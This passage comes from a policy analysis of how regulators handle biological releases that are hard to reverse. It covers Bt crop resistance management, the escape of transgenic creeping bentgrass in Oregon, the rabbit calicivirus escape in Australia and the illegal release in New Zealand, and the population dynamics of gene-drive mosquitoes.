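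### What the US regulator required

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates Bt crops in the United States because the plants make their own pesticide, and it allows their release in steps. It issues short-term registrations for field tests of ten acres or more and for growing seed to sell. These registrations limit acreage and set rules for containing the crop (*Implicit Precaution*, 2018). The agency has also put time limits on commercial registrations, so companies must apply again to keep selling, as they did for Bt maize in 2010.

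Every commercial registration comes with a plan for managing resistance. EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* sets out the current refuges. For maize with a single toxin against caterpillars, the refuge is 20 per cent in the Corn Belt and 50 per cent in cotton-growing regions. It is larger in cotton-growing regions because one insect, which farmers call the corn earworm on maize and the cotton bollworm on cotton, can meet Bt toxins in both crops in one season. Pyramids, which make two or more toxins against the same pest, need only 5 and 20 per cent respectively, because an insect that survives one toxin will usually die from another. Most separate refuges must be within half a mile of the Bt crop so that insects from the two can meet and mate.

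The agency developed much of this after the crops were on sale. It registered the first ones in 1995, and its scientific advisers helped settle the core measures, including refuges, at meetings in 1998 and 2000.

The companies that sell the seed do most of the enforcement, using anonymous grower surveys and farm visits. A grower without the right refuge gets a warning letter the first time, and can lose access to the company's Bt seed after two years in a row. Growers still have a reason to skip the refuge, because it lowers their yield now and mainly protects their neighbours later. Linacre and Thompson, in *The Emergence of Insect Resistance in Bt-Corn*, also found that farmers' short-term incentives worked against the rules. Laxminarayan and Fischer reported that as many as 29 per cent of growers might not be complying, and discussed charging farmers a fee for using up pests' susceptibility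 to Bt. For some kinds of Bt maize, companies now mix ordinary seed into the bag, so growers plant the refuge automatically.

The companies must also look for resistance each year by testing insects and investigating reports of unexpected damage. If they find a resistant population, they must contain it, for example with other insecticides, crop rotation or less use of the failing toxin in that area. Since 2016, however, EPA has not required them to test randomly collected corn rootworms, a beetle pest of maize, and has relied on damage reports instead. In the one-gene example, farmers would notice damage only in the last few generations, too late for containment to preserve much of the toxin's effectiveness.

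### Withdrawing the crop afterwards

Resistant insects remain after a regulator cancels a registration. They become rarer only if resistance reduces their reproductive success where there is no toxin. Carrière and Tabashnik estimate that this reduction averages 14 per cent in cases where resistance has caused trouble on farms, and that it mostly affects insects with two copies of the resistance allele.

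Suppose that the regulator withdraws the crop when the allele's frequency is 50 per cent, and no susceptible insects arrive from elsewhere. In the one-gene model with a 14 per cent handicap, the frequency takes about 70 generations to fall to 10 per cent, and more than 700 to fall to 1 per cent. The decline slows for the same reason that the rise was slow to start. When the allele is rare, nearly all copies are in insects with only one copy, and these insects have no handicap. At five generations a year, returning to 1 per cent would take well over a century. Immigration could speed this up, but if resistance is widespread, the insects that arrive may be resistant too.

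EPA has seldom cancelled a registration. Its *Current and Previously Registered Section 3 Plant-Incorporated Protectant (PIP) Registrations* (2025) has 49 entries for toxins and other pest-control traits, of which five are cancelled, most recently in 2010. The cotton toxin Cry1Ac, registered in 1995, is still active although US bollworms became resistant to it years ago. The rules can change while a registration stays active, and EPA has tightened those for rootworm and set up a process to phase out products with a single toxin against it. But the power to revoke a registration was a poor substitute for the ability to reverse resistance, and was useful mainly because it let EPA require refuges before resistance appeared.

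### Twenty-five years of results

Entomologists use "practical resistance" only for cases in which more than half of the insects in a population are resistant and the crop works less well in the field (Tabashnik and Carrière, *Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops and prospects for sustainability*). The broadest review, *Global patterns of insect resistance to transgenic Bt crops* (Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière, 2023), covers 73 cases, each one pest's response to one toxin in one country.

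| Outcome by 2020 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Practical resistance | 26 |
| Early warning: less susceptible, but no evidence of reduced control in the field | 17 |
| No decrease in susceptibility | 30 |

Cases of practical resistance rose from three in 2005 to 26. The 26 cases involve nine species of moth and two of beetle, in seven countries, and nine different toxins. In a talk, Tabashnik updated the count to 30 out of 80 cases by 2022. Some of the rise must come from farmers growing more kinds of Bt crop and researchers testing more insects, but the toxins were clearly failing more often.

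Pests took just over five years on average to evolve practical resistance in the 16 cases known by 2016, according to the Genetic Literacy Project (2017). That average excludes pests that had not yet become resistant, some of them after 20 years, so it does not predict how soon pests will resist a new crop. The early predictions of rapid failure were right about some pests, as was Gilligan's doubt that resistance is inevitable.

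Dose accounts for part of the difference. In an earlier review that Carrière and Tabashnik cite, resistance was recessive in six of nine cases where resistant insects stayed below 1 per cent, and in none of the five cases of practical resistance. Their own results suggest that resistant insects also survived less well on Bt crops where the crops had lasted. Survival there was 43 per cent of that on ordinary plants, compared with 76 per cent where practical resistance had evolved. The evidence that resistant insects also had a larger handicap without the toxin where the crops had lasted is weaker. The handicap averages 30 per cent in those cases and 14 per cent in the others when they exclude the sugarcane borer. Including the borer lowers the first figure to 21 per cent, and the difference could then easily be chance.

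Tabashnik's comparison of Australia and the United States suggests that refuges also mattered. Both countries introduced Cry1Ac cotton in 1996, and in both the dose was too low for the local bollworms. Australia required a 70 per cent refuge, switched completely to two-toxin cotton in 2004, and moved to three toxins in 2016. Its two bollworm species are still susceptible to all three. The United States required a refuge of as little as 4 per cent, and its bollworm was resistant to Cry1Ac by 2002. Farmers there grew two-toxin cotton alongside one-toxin cotton from 2003 to 2010, which let the bollworm evolve resistance to the toxins one at a time, and it is now resistant to both.

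If 26 per cent of insects with one copy of the resistance allele survived in both countries, the frequency of a rare allele would rise by about 11 per cent a generation with Australia's refuge and sevenfold with the American minimum. The actual difference was smaller because bollworms also feed on other plants. The bollworm species also differ between the countries, so refuges may not explain all of the difference.

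American farmers now depend heavily on a newer toxin, Vip3A. Martin (2026) reports in *Bt Corn Stands Strong Against Insect Threats* that, in South Carolina field trials, maize with Vip3A was best protected against corn earworm, while resistance had made some older toxins less effective. The 2023 review already lists Vip3A among its early warnings of resistance.

### Resistance where nobody was looking

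Control of the European corn borer was the model success for Bt maize. It lasted more than two decades in North America, and the monitoring that regulators required found no resistance. In 2018, however, researchers documented resistance to the toxin Cry1Fa in Nova Scotia, and soon afterwards in Quebec and Manitoba.

Smith, Farhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer*, explain why the tests missed the borer's resistance. Companies had collected larvae where farmers grew the most maize and the most Bt maize, presumably because they expected resistance there first. Resistance turned up instead in places with little maize and short growing seasons, where nobody had sampled. Bt maize had also made the borer so scarce that researchers often had to breed colonies from a handful of larvae before they had enough to test. They probably lost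 many resistant insects in the process, because resistance is a disadvantage when the toxin is absent.

Smith and colleagues tried a simpler method, growing Bt and ordinary maize side by side and looking for damage. Between 2019 and 2023 they found the first evidence of corn borers resistant to two more toxins, Cry1Ab and Cry1A.105. At one Quebec site in 2022, they found insect damage on 32 per cent of the Cry1Fa ears they examined. They found no corn borer feeding on the ears of a sweetcorn that combined Cry1A.105 with a second toxin. The results are easy to interpret, but the method finds insects that can already damage the crop, so it is most useful for stopping resistance from spreading between regions.

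### Recovery in China, eradication in the United States

Bt cotton has had different results against the pink bollworm, an invasive moth whose larvae eat cotton, in each of the world's three largest cotton-growing countries. In India, where refuges were scarce, the insect overcame both toxins in the country's Bt cotton in less than ten years. In China, Tabashnik reports, resistance to the toxin Cry1Ac rose while refuges were scarce and fell when they became more abundant. This is the best evidence that susceptibility can recover while a Bt crop remains in use. But *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops* classes the Chinese case as a shift in laboratory tests with little documented failure in the field, so resistance was still at a fairly early stage when the recovery began.

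The risk of resistance looked high in Arizona because the moth fed mainly on cotton, bred five times a year and had already evolved resistance in the laboratory. More than half of the state's cotton was Bt from 1997. Farmers relied on refuges for the first ten years, and resistance did not appear. From 2006 they planted Bt cotton almost everywhere, and aircraft released large numbers of sterile moths to replace the refuges. A resistant survivor would most likely mate with a sterile moth and leave no offspring.

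The programme released 11.4 billion sterile moths in the state by 2014, releasing ten times as many per hectare on ordinary cotton as on Bt cotton. Tabashnik's colleagues simulated the two methods and found that their combined effect on the moth was far greater than the sum of their separate effects. From 2010 to 2018, inspectors opened 86,413 bolls of ordinary cotton and found no larvae. The US Department of Agriculture declared the pink bollworm eradicated in 2018. Cotton growers cut their insecticide use by 82 per cent and saved $192 million between 2014 and 2019. Because the programme removed the pest, the EPA no longer requires a refuge for Bt cotton in Arizona, California, New Mexico and west Texas.

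## Two field trials that escaped: creeping bentgrass and rabbit calicivirus

Refuges and limits on acreage work only if the crop stays where farmers sow it. In 2003 a herbicide-tolerant grass for golf courses spread beyond its test fields in Oregon while the regulator was still considering whether to approve it. In 1995 a virus that Australian scientists were testing on an island for rabbit control reached the mainland and killed millions of rabbits. The trials were supposed to come before a decision about release, but the escapes settled part of that decision in advance.

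### Why bentgrass is hard to contain

Creeping bentgrass forms a dense, even turf that suits putting greens. In the 1990s the lawn-care company Scotts and the seed company Monsanto began developing a version that survives glyphosate, so that groundskeepers could spray a whole green and kill only the weeds. It would have been the first genetically modified grass on the market.

Maize leaves no surviving plants after a British winter, but creeping bentgrass lives for years. It spreads through stems that creep along the ground and take root, seeds about the size of a flea, and pollen carried by the wind. *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass* (Zapiola and Mallory-Smith, 2017) cites estimates that 1 per cent of the pollen is still viable two hours after the plant sheds it. In that time a breeze of 10 kilometres an hour can carry it 20 kilometres. The grass also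 grows wild in all 50 American states and can cross with at least 13 related species there, according to the *Record of Decision* from the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which regulates modified plants for the US Department of Agriculture.

In April 2003 Scotts and Monsanto asked APHIS to deregulate the grass, which would have let anyone grow it without a permit. Farmers had sown about 162 hectares of it in Jefferson County, Oregon, the year before. The state's agriculture department had chosen this irrigated area, surrounded by dry sagebrush, to keep the grass away from the Willamette Valley's billion-dollar seed industry. Scotts also had two smaller sites in Canyon County, Idaho.

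APHIS authorised these plantings as field trials, but their purpose was to produce seed, according to High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon*. Dozens of earlier trials had already supplied the evidence for the petition, so the largest planting added little to what the regulator needed to know, yet it carried much of the risk of escape. Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist at Oregon State University and co-author of the 2017 study, told the magazine she had warned APHIS about this. In her view, permitting the seed fields amounted to deregulating the grass, because its biology practically guaranteed it would spread.

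### How the gene got out

The Oregon fields flowered in June 2003. Watrud, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass*, collected seed from wild grasses and from ordinary bentgrass plants that served as pollen traps. They grew the seed in a greenhouse, sprayed the seedlings with glyphosate and ran genetic tests on the survivors. Of the 138 trap plants, 75 had produced resistant offspring, as had 29 of the 69 wild plants. The farthest of these plants was 13 miles (21 kilometres) beyond the edge of the official control area, though most were downwind and within about two kilometres of it.

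These figures count every plant with at least one resistant seedling, so they make the gene flow look greater than it was. Watrud and colleagues found resistance in only 0.03 to 0.04 per cent of seedlings from the wild plants they studied. Nearer the fields, Zapiola and Mallory-Smith found resistance in 2.7 per cent of the seedlings from ordinary creeping bentgrass in 2003, but those seedlings came from four plants.

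Then, in mid-August, two windstorms hit the harvested grass as it lay drying in rows and blew seed heads out of the fields. Seed turned out to spread the gene more than pollen did. By 2006, none of the 3,494 seedlings that Zapiola and Mallory-Smith raised from ordinary creeping bentgrass was resistant, so pollen was hardly spreading the gene to that species any more. Yet 62 per cent of the creeping bentgrass plants they tested along canals, ditches and roadsides carried it. From 2004 to 2006, between 90 and 99 per cent of the seed produced by the escaped plants was resistant.

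Farmers and irrigation staff sprayed glyphosate along the waterways, which killed the ordinary bentgrass and left room for the resistant plants. Away from the ditches the gene was much rarer. In *Establishment of transgenic herbicide-resistant creeping bentgrass*, Reichman, Watrud and colleagues (2006) found it in only nine of 20,400 samples from uncultivated land outside the control area, although two of the nine plants were growing in a national grassland. Where nobody sprays, the gene seems to give the grass neither an advantage nor a handicap, so natural selection would not remove it if the spraying stopped. Insects that resist Bt toxins, by contrast, are usually less fit than susceptible insects once the toxin is gone.

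### Why removal failed

Scotts started removing the escaped plants around Jefferson County soon after the storms. But in 2010, landowners found the grass along irrigation ditches in Malheur County, Oregon, where nobody had run a trial. It had probably crossed the Snake River from the old Idaho fields. Contractors sprayed weedkillers other than glyphosate in spring and autumn. In summer, when the grass flowered, the ditches were full, and glyphosate was the only weedkiller they could legally use near water.

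Hybrids made the work harder still, because people looking for bentgrass may not recognise them. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith confirmed 82 resistant seedlings whose mothers were redtop, a related grass, and one cross with a more distant relative, rabbitfoot grass. They found resistant plants on every visit from 2008 to 2016.

Removal did reduce the number of plants. In spring 2015 Scotts surveyed about 72,500 hectares and found 478 plants in Malheur County, 116 in Jefferson County and 30 in Canyon County, according to APHIS's *The Scotts Company and Monsanto Company Petition* (2016). Ellis (2018) reported in the farming newspaper Capital Press that the company counted 42 per cent fewer plants in Malheur County in autumn 2017 than a year earlier. Scotts credited a new permit to use glufosinate over water. These counts come from Scotts, which let the grass escape, and cover only the plants its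 surveyors found. The county's weed inspector complained that Scotts would not share its data or say where it had treated the grass. Nobody High Country News interviewed in 2018 expected to eradicate the grass.

The damage has been modest so far. The grass traps sediment and slows the water in canals, and farmers worry that traces of it will turn up in exports to countries that reject modified crops. Control reportedly costs $250,000 a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, paying that for ever is equivalent to paying $5 million now. In 2007 Scotts paid a penalty of $500,000, which was the legal maximum and would cover two years of control. The payment settled allegations that included letting the Oregon grass persist in the environment and breaking trial rules in 19 states (APHIS's *Noncompliance History*).

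### Approval after the escape

The first petition stalled. Government biologists worried about two endangered plants and a butterfly, and the Forest Service did not want to lose the use of glyphosate to kill bentgrass on its land. The companies withdrew the petition and submitted a new one in October 2015, for a grass that they now promised never to sell. They had already agreed with the Department of Agriculture that Scotts would continue controlling the escaped plants for three more years and give technical advice until 2023, but would have no duty to pay for removal after that. In January 2017 APHIS deregulated the grass (APHIS 2017).

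APHIS could not recall the bentgrass when it legalised it, but the law would probably have led to the same decision without an escape. The agency could refuse a petition only if the plant was a "plant pest", a category meant for insects, microbes and parasites that injure plants. A plant that was only a nuisance did not qualify, and by 2018 APHIS had not refused any of the 127 petitions it had received. It had also compared resistant bentgrass with the ordinary kind and concluded that neither was more likely than the other to become a weed.

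Other parts of the safety case relied on Scotts not selling the grass. APHIS concluded that no endangered species would be exposed to it, partly because Scotts had destroyed its commercial seed and would not grow more. The agency expected little further gene flow to wild relatives for a similar reason. These are good reasons to expect little harm from the decision, but they are not evidence that the grass would be safe on thousands of golf courses. APHIS also wrote that it had no jurisdiction over the plants already growing wild, so neither approval nor refusal would affect them.

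The failed recall helps explain why the companies would seek approval for a product they had abandoned. A lawyer at the Center for Food Safety, which had sued to stop the grass, speculated that they wanted to avoid liability. Scotts declined to comment. Responsibility for the grass moved to the people who owned the ditches. Malheur County had listed it as a noxious weed in May 2016, which obliges landowners to remove it. Wayne Parrott, a biotechnology expert at the University of Georgia, thought APHIS had no choice, while Mallory-Smith thought it had set a dangerous precedent for other companies whose products escape. Both could be right, since an agency can follow the law and still teach developers that an escape will cost them little.

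Jerry Erstrom, who chaired the county's weed board, proposed making Scotts put $4 million in escrow to fund control of the bentgrass. At 5 per cent interest, that would yield $200,000 a year, enough to cover most of the reported cost. APHIS would have had much more leverage to demand such a bond in 2002, when Scotts still needed permission to plant.

### The trial on Wardang Island

European rabbits have been a pest in Australia since a settler released them for hunting in 1859. In the 1950s CSIRO, the national science agency, introduced the virus that causes myxomatosis, but the survivors evolved resistance. By 1995 there were around 300 million rabbits. CSIRO's next candidate was the virus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, known in Australia as rabbit calicivirus. It had kept rabbit numbers down in Europe.

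Scientists spent several years in a high-security laboratory checking that the virus infected only rabbits. They could not learn there how many wild rabbits the virus would kill, how well the survivors would breed, how long the virus would last, or how it would interact with myxomatosis. To find out, they began a trial in March 1995 on Wardang Island, four kilometres off the coast of South Australia. They quarantined a square kilometre, fenced in individual warrens, checked the fences daily and took blood from wild rabbits outside. They also trapped and sprayed insects, so they had thought of insects as a possible route for the virus to spread. The official release was due in 1998, according to CSIRO's *Rabbit calicivirus*.

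The virus got out after about six months. Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) traces the escape to an experiment that began on 13 September:

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18–20 September | Warm weather brings out insects, and the virus probably begins to spread between sites inside the quarantine area |
| 24 September | Traps just outside the area catch blowflies that later test positive for the virus |
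| 29 September | Staff find an infected rabbit outside the area |
| 12 October | Infected rabbits turn up on the mainland opposite the island |
| 28 October | The disease appears at Yunta and Gum Creek, far inland |

The virus from Yunta was genetically identical to the island's, while virus from the nearby coast differed slightly. The simplest explanation is that the virus travelled straight from the island to Yunta, and reconstructions of insect movements suggest that day-flying insects could have carried it there between 12 and 14 October. A later history, CSIRO's *Myxomatosis to control rabbits*, names bushflies or mosquitoes as the most likely carriers. The 1996 analysis fits blowflies better, because bushflies from the same traps tested negative. However, a single sample is not enough to rule bushflies out.

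If those dates are right, staff had about two weeks after finding the infected rabbit before the virus jumped far inland. They poisoned the island's rabbits, ripped up and fumigated the warrens, and recorded the last active case there on 19 October. But carcasses, a possible source of virus for flies, were probably most common in the same weeks. The emergency plan failed even though the trial's monitoring had worked reasonably well.

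### From escape to official release

The virus soon reached a site in the Flinders Ranges where researchers were already counting rabbits. It cut their number by 95 per cent in November alone, according to *The initial impact of rabbit hemorrhagic disease on European rabbit populations* (1998). By December it was in Queensland. *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations* (Story, Berman and colleagues, 2004) estimates that the virus crossed Queensland at 91 kilometres a month or more. Its early effects there varied widely, and in one case rabbit density rose by 81 per cent. Nationally, rabbit numbers fell by about 60 per cent, with the steepest declines in dry country. Within two years there were early signs that vegetation was responding.

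Australia began deliberate releases in 1996. *Sickness in Australia* (1996), from the animal-advocacy newspaper *Animal People*, describes them as the second introduction, after an escape that had given officials experience of the consequences. The escape showed how the disease behaved across a continent, including that its spread slowed in the heat of an inland summer, which nobody could have learned on a small island. But because the virus was already in Australia, officials could decide only whether to help it spread.

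The escape also meant that scientists could not choose when and where to first release the virus. In the Flinders Ranges, about 3 per cent of the rabbits caught the disease and survived with antibodies, and most of these survivors were three to seven weeks old when infected. A release when there are many young rabbits may therefore leave more immune adults. The virus escaped in spring, and scientists might have chosen a different season.

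The virus later became less effective. Rabbits began to develop resistance in the 2000s, according to PestSmart's *Key facts about rabbit biocontrol in Australia*. In 2009 researchers identified a harmless calicivirus, already common in Australian rabbits, that partly protects them from the lethal one. This helps explain why the lethal virus works less well in cool, wet areas, where the harmless one circulates. Longer testing might have found the harmless virus sooner, but probably only if scientists had sampled rabbits well beyond Wardang Island.

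### New Zealand's refusal

On 2 July 1997, New Zealand's Deputy Director-General of Agriculture declined a formal application to import the virus to control the country's rabbits. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) saga, a biosecurity/bio-control fiasco* (1998) identifies two separate considerations in the decision: the risk to ecosystems and other species, and how well the virus would control rabbits and who would manage it.

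Within weeks, rumours spread that the virus was loose in the South Island. Ministry staff then confirmed it in dead rabbits near Cromwell and said privately that they could not eradicate it, according to Otago Daily Times' *1997*. The Commissioner's report says that persons unknown imported the virus and farmers then spread it widely, though people often say that farmers imported it. In March 1998 the New Zealand Parliament's *Biosecurity (Rabbit Calicivirus) Amendment Act 1998* (1998) exempted the virus from part of an older law on animals and validated regulations the government had made about it the year before.

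The illegal release was probably a poor way to get the benefit. Jack Craw, a biosecurity manager for Auckland's regional council, later told the NZ Herald that in some cases it had only made rabbits immune. His council and nine others went on to seek an official release. *Factors influencing the epidemiology*, a field study in an area with few rabbits, found that the virus's effect on rabbit numbers varied greatly, and suggested that people had overstated both the expected benefits and the ecological risks. Most of the farmers surveyed in the study nevertheless thought the virus had been worth having.

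In 2018 the Ministry for Primary Industries approved another strain, K5, from Korea, and this time the applicant, a regional council, waited for permission. The ministry chose K5 because it can better overcome the protection that the harmless calicivirus gives, according to its *Application for approval of use of Rabbit Haemorrhagic Virus Disease RHDV1-K5*.

### Counting the chance of escape

A trial that might escape carries a risk of becoming a full release. The two-period maize example can show how much that risk matters. The product in that example had a 0.8 chance of a later benefit of 40 and a 0.2 chance of a loss of 60. Approving it at once was worth 30, including an early benefit of 10, while giving up that early benefit to learn the outcome first was worth 32. Suppose a contained trial would reveal the outcome.

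If the organism escapes just before the regulator decides, the regulator gets the average outcome, worth 20. With a probability of escape of q, the trial is therefore worth

32 − 12q.

The 12 is the quasi-option value, which an escape destroys. The trial is better than immediate approval only if the chance of escape is below one in six.

The tolerable chance depends on the size of the possible loss. In the table, the probability of harm is fixed at 0.2, and "best alternative" means the better of approving now and never releasing.

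| Loss if harmful | Value of approving now | Best alternative to a trial | Highest tolerable chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | Approve now | 17% |
| 300 | −18 | Never release | 53% |
| 3,000 | −558 | Never release | 5% |

With a loss of 300, even a leaky trial is worthwhile, because an escape does damage only if the product is harmful, which is unlikely, and without the trial nobody would get the benefit. With a loss of 3,000, a one-in-ten chance of escape is too high to justify the trial. In these figures, an escape counts as full release. That was roughly true of the virus, which spreads by itself, but not of the grass, which has persisted for years in a few irrigated districts without spreading widely across the West. When any release is certain to spread everywhere, as in the variant of Gans's model, q is 1 and the trial has no value as a warning.

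Laboratory tests change the comparison because they usually cannot cause an escape. Suppose a laboratory test takes as long as the trial and detects a share s of harmful products, and the regulator would release anything that passes. With the original loss of 60, the test is worth 32 − 12(1 − s). A field trial that reveals everything is better only if its chance of escape is lower than the laboratory test's chance of missing the harm. If the laboratory test would detect 90 per cent of harmful products, the trial must be more than 90 per cent likely to stay contained. The most frightening harm from the rabbit virus was infection of native animals, which laboratory tests were well suited to detect. The island trial was mainly meant to show how well the virus would work.

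New Zealand faced the same calculation without holding a trial. A regulator who delays release to wait for better information keeps the choice only if nobody else can release the organism. If q is the chance that someone releases it illegally in the meantime, waiting is again worth 32 − 12q, so a one-in-six chance of smuggling removes the case for delay. This is uncomfortable because it gives the most influence to the people most willing to break the law. The regulator can instead try to make smuggling less likely. The Commissioner traced the illegal import to interrelated social, economic and scientific issues, including trust, so stricter border checks might not have been enough.

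The MISTIC formula from the crop studies works poorly for such an organism because it applies the hurdle rate only to reversible benefits. A virus keeps killing rabbits even if people no longer want it to, so nearly all its benefit would count as irreversible. The hurdle rate would then barely affect the decision, and a regulator would release the virus whenever its expected benefits exceeded its expected costs, as though waiting had no value. Yet the benefits were highly uncertain, and they shrank as rabbits became resistant, even though the virus stayed. An analyst would have to treat the benefit of a biological control as both irreversible and unpredictable, and include the chance that a better strain will become available.

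It is difficult to estimate q beforehand, but the chance of an escape grows with time. A site with a 2 per cent chance of escape each month has a 52 per cent chance of at least one escape in three years. Gans suggests staying at the same scale for longer when signals are slow, but with an organism that can escape, each extra season adds to the risk of losing control of it. Larger trials carry a similar risk. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith argue that greenhouse and small-plot studies are too small to capture how far genes move, but the 162 hectares of bentgrass that showed this also spread the gene into the ditches.

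Some things about the grass could have been learned without that risk. Golf clubs keep greens mown so short that the grass rarely flowers, and mown plots could have shown how well glyphosate controlled the weeds in them. Measuring gene flow required flowering plants, though probably not a whole commercial seed crop. APHIS could also have barred seed production until it had ruled on the petition, which would have delayed Scotts in building up its seed stock.

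## Gene-drive mosquitoes

Researchers developing gene-drive mosquitoes want them to spread, whereas the rabbit virus left Wardang Island against the plans of the scientists testing it. The gene-drive researchers hope a small release could make malaria mosquitoes scarce, or unable to carry the parasite, over large areas, including places with little health care. But the mosquitoes' ability to spread also makes a field trial hard to keep small.

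### How a homing drive spreads

Chromosomes come in pairs, and a gene on only one of a pair normally reaches half of a mosquito's offspring. A homing drive is a piece of DNA that gets copied onto the other chromosome. It carries instructions for a cutting enzyme, usually Cas9, and for a guide molecule that leads the enzyme to the matching place on the partner chromosome. The enzyme cuts the partner chromosome in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. The cell often repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as a template, which copies the drive into the partner. The mosquito then passes the drive to nearly all its offspring.

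In 2003, the biologist Austin Burt raised the possibility of using DNA-cutting enzymes to drive genes through mosquito populations, according to *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), a report by the US National Academies. The idea became practical with CRISPR, a gene-editing system that includes the enzyme Cas9, because researchers can easily change where Cas9 cuts.

Let q be the drive's share of all gene copies at its place on the chromosome, and c the conversion rate, the chance that a mosquito with one copy converts the other. If mosquitoes mate at random, a share q² has two copies of the drive and passes it to all offspring. A share 2q(1 − q) has one copy and passes it to (1 + c)/2 of them. If the drive does not affect how many offspring its carriers have, its share in the next generation is

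q' = q² + q(1 − q)(1 + c) = q(1 + c(1 − q)).

With a conversion rate of 0.95, a mosquito with one copy of the drive passes it to 97.5 per cent of its offspring. While the drive is rare, its share of gene copies nearly doubles every generation. The table starts with a release that brings this share to 0.1 per cent.

| Generation | Drive's share if 95% of conversions succeed | Drive's share if 50% succeed and each failure creates resistance |
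|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 19% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 54% | 5% |
| 12 | 94% | 11% |
| 15 | More than 99% | 27% |
| 20 | More than 99% | 48% |

Releasing fewer mosquitoes delays the drive's spread only a little. In a population of a million, one mosquito with two copies of the drive carries a millionth of the gene copies. If its descendants survive the first few generations, when chance could easily wipe them out, the efficient drive passes half of all gene copies in the 21st generation. At one generation a month, that would take less than two years.

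### What slows a drive down

Sometimes the cell repairs the cut by joining the loose ends, which can alter the sequence so that the guide no longer recognises it. This creates a resistance allele, a version of the site that the drive cannot convert. Some wild mosquitoes may already have one. In *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018), a working group of malaria and mosquito specialists expects resistance to the first drives to emerge eventually, as it has to insecticides and malaria drugs.

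Resistance affects how far a drive spreads more than whether it starts to spread. In the right-hand column of the table, only half of the conversions succeed. The drive still grows by about 50 per cent a generation while it is rare, because almost every copy it is paired with is ordinary. It levels off at half of all gene copies, when no ordinary copies are left to convert.

Noble, Adlam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more detailed simulations in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations* (2018). Resistance kept drives from taking over large populations completely, but even the least effective drives reported by then were likely to invade and to spread to other populations connected by very little migration. Supporters of malaria drives can accept this result because they want the drive to spread, but it is a much bigger problem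 for anyone who wants to hold a local trial first.

A drive can also spread while harming its carriers. If carrying the drive reduces a mosquito's offspring by a fraction s, a rare drive multiplies by (1 + c)(1 − s) each generation, where c is the conversion rate. With a conversion rate of 0.95, it spreads as long as s is below about 49 per cent, while an ordinary gene that reduced offspring at all would decline. The harm matters more later, when mosquitoes with resistance alleles leave more offspring than those with the drive and gradually replace them. Selection for resistance is strongest if the drive is meant to shrink the population, for example by making females infertile. A drive might therefore spread across a region, lose its effect on malaria, and leave behind altered genes that nobody can remove.

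Isolation is the remaining limit on a drive's spread. James and colleagues concentrate on the *Anopheles gambiae* complex, eight closely related species that live only in Africa and include some of the continent's most important carriers of malaria. The sea should keep a drive in these species from reaching other continents, unless mosquitoes are carried there as stowaways. National borders within Africa would not stop it. Distance and limited interbreeding between local populations would slow the spread, but the formula doesn't include either factor.

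### Where phased testing breaks down

The National Academies divide research on gene drives into five phases. In phase 0, researchers plan the work and set thresholds for success. Phase 1 takes place in the laboratory and in cages. Phase 2 moves to the field, under conditions that restrict the organism's ability to disperse or persist. Phase 3 is a series of releases into the open environment, and phase 4 is surveillance after general release. Researchers can return to an earlier phase depending on the results.

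The scheme adapts one that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2014 for all genetically modified mosquitoes. The second edition, WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021), keeps the phases. It covers various types of gene drive at each phase, according to Alliance for Science's *WHO issues new guidelines for GM mosquito R&D* (2021). It also sets clearer criteria for moving from one phase to the next, according to *WHO issues new guidance for research on genetically modified mosquitoes* by FNIH, an American foundation that worked on both editions.

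Phase 2 trials are meant to be confined so that they can be stopped, but a self-sustaining gene drive makes stopping them difficult. The National Academies suggest using traps, hand-held suction devices and insecticide to end a trial that goes wrong. These may be enough if the modified genes dwindle without further releases. With a self-sustaining drive, they would have to remove practically every carrier, including any that had already left the trial area. An outdoor cage avoids this problem only as long as no mosquitoes escape, and it excludes most of the ecosystem.

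James and colleagues concluded that it might be difficult or even undesirable to draw clear boundaries between phases of testing beyond the laboratory. They describe field testing as "a continuum of expanding releases" and treat the end of laboratory testing as a major decision point, as it is for biological control agents. The first field release should be as isolated as practicable. Later releases would measure the effect on mosquitoes, and then on malaria.

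This arrangement fits the variant of Gans's model in which an organism spreads everywhere by the second period. In that variant, a small first release has no value as a warning, and only learning before release can change the outcome. In reality, a drive would take time to cross a continent, so a warning could come while most of the continent was still unaffected. But the warning would help only if someone could stop the spread. Later releases would still be useful for learning whether the drive works and whether to build another for a different species.

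Cage experiments and computer models therefore matter more, as does agreeing beforehand what counts as harm. One question is whether spread into related species is harmful. In the National Academies' hypothetical list of targets for a gene-drive organism, hybridisation with neighbouring species must stay below 1 per cent over ten generations. James and colleagues assume that researchers would modify one species of the *gambiae* complex and then transfer the drive to its relatives, either in the laboratory or through natural hybridisation. They also want researchers to check how far genes flow into non-target species. A regulator would need to decide which relatives are targets before the first release, because the drive could cross between them afterwards.

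### Designs that keep early steps small

Several designs could restore some of the benefits of staging. The simplest is to release sterile males. Scientists in South Africa have spent a decade learning to rear and sterilise male *Anopheles arabiensis*, which belongs to the same species complex. Wild females mate only once, so those that mate with sterile males leave no offspring (Wits University, *The future of malaria control is … more mosquitoes?*, 2026). The effect ends soon after the releases stop.

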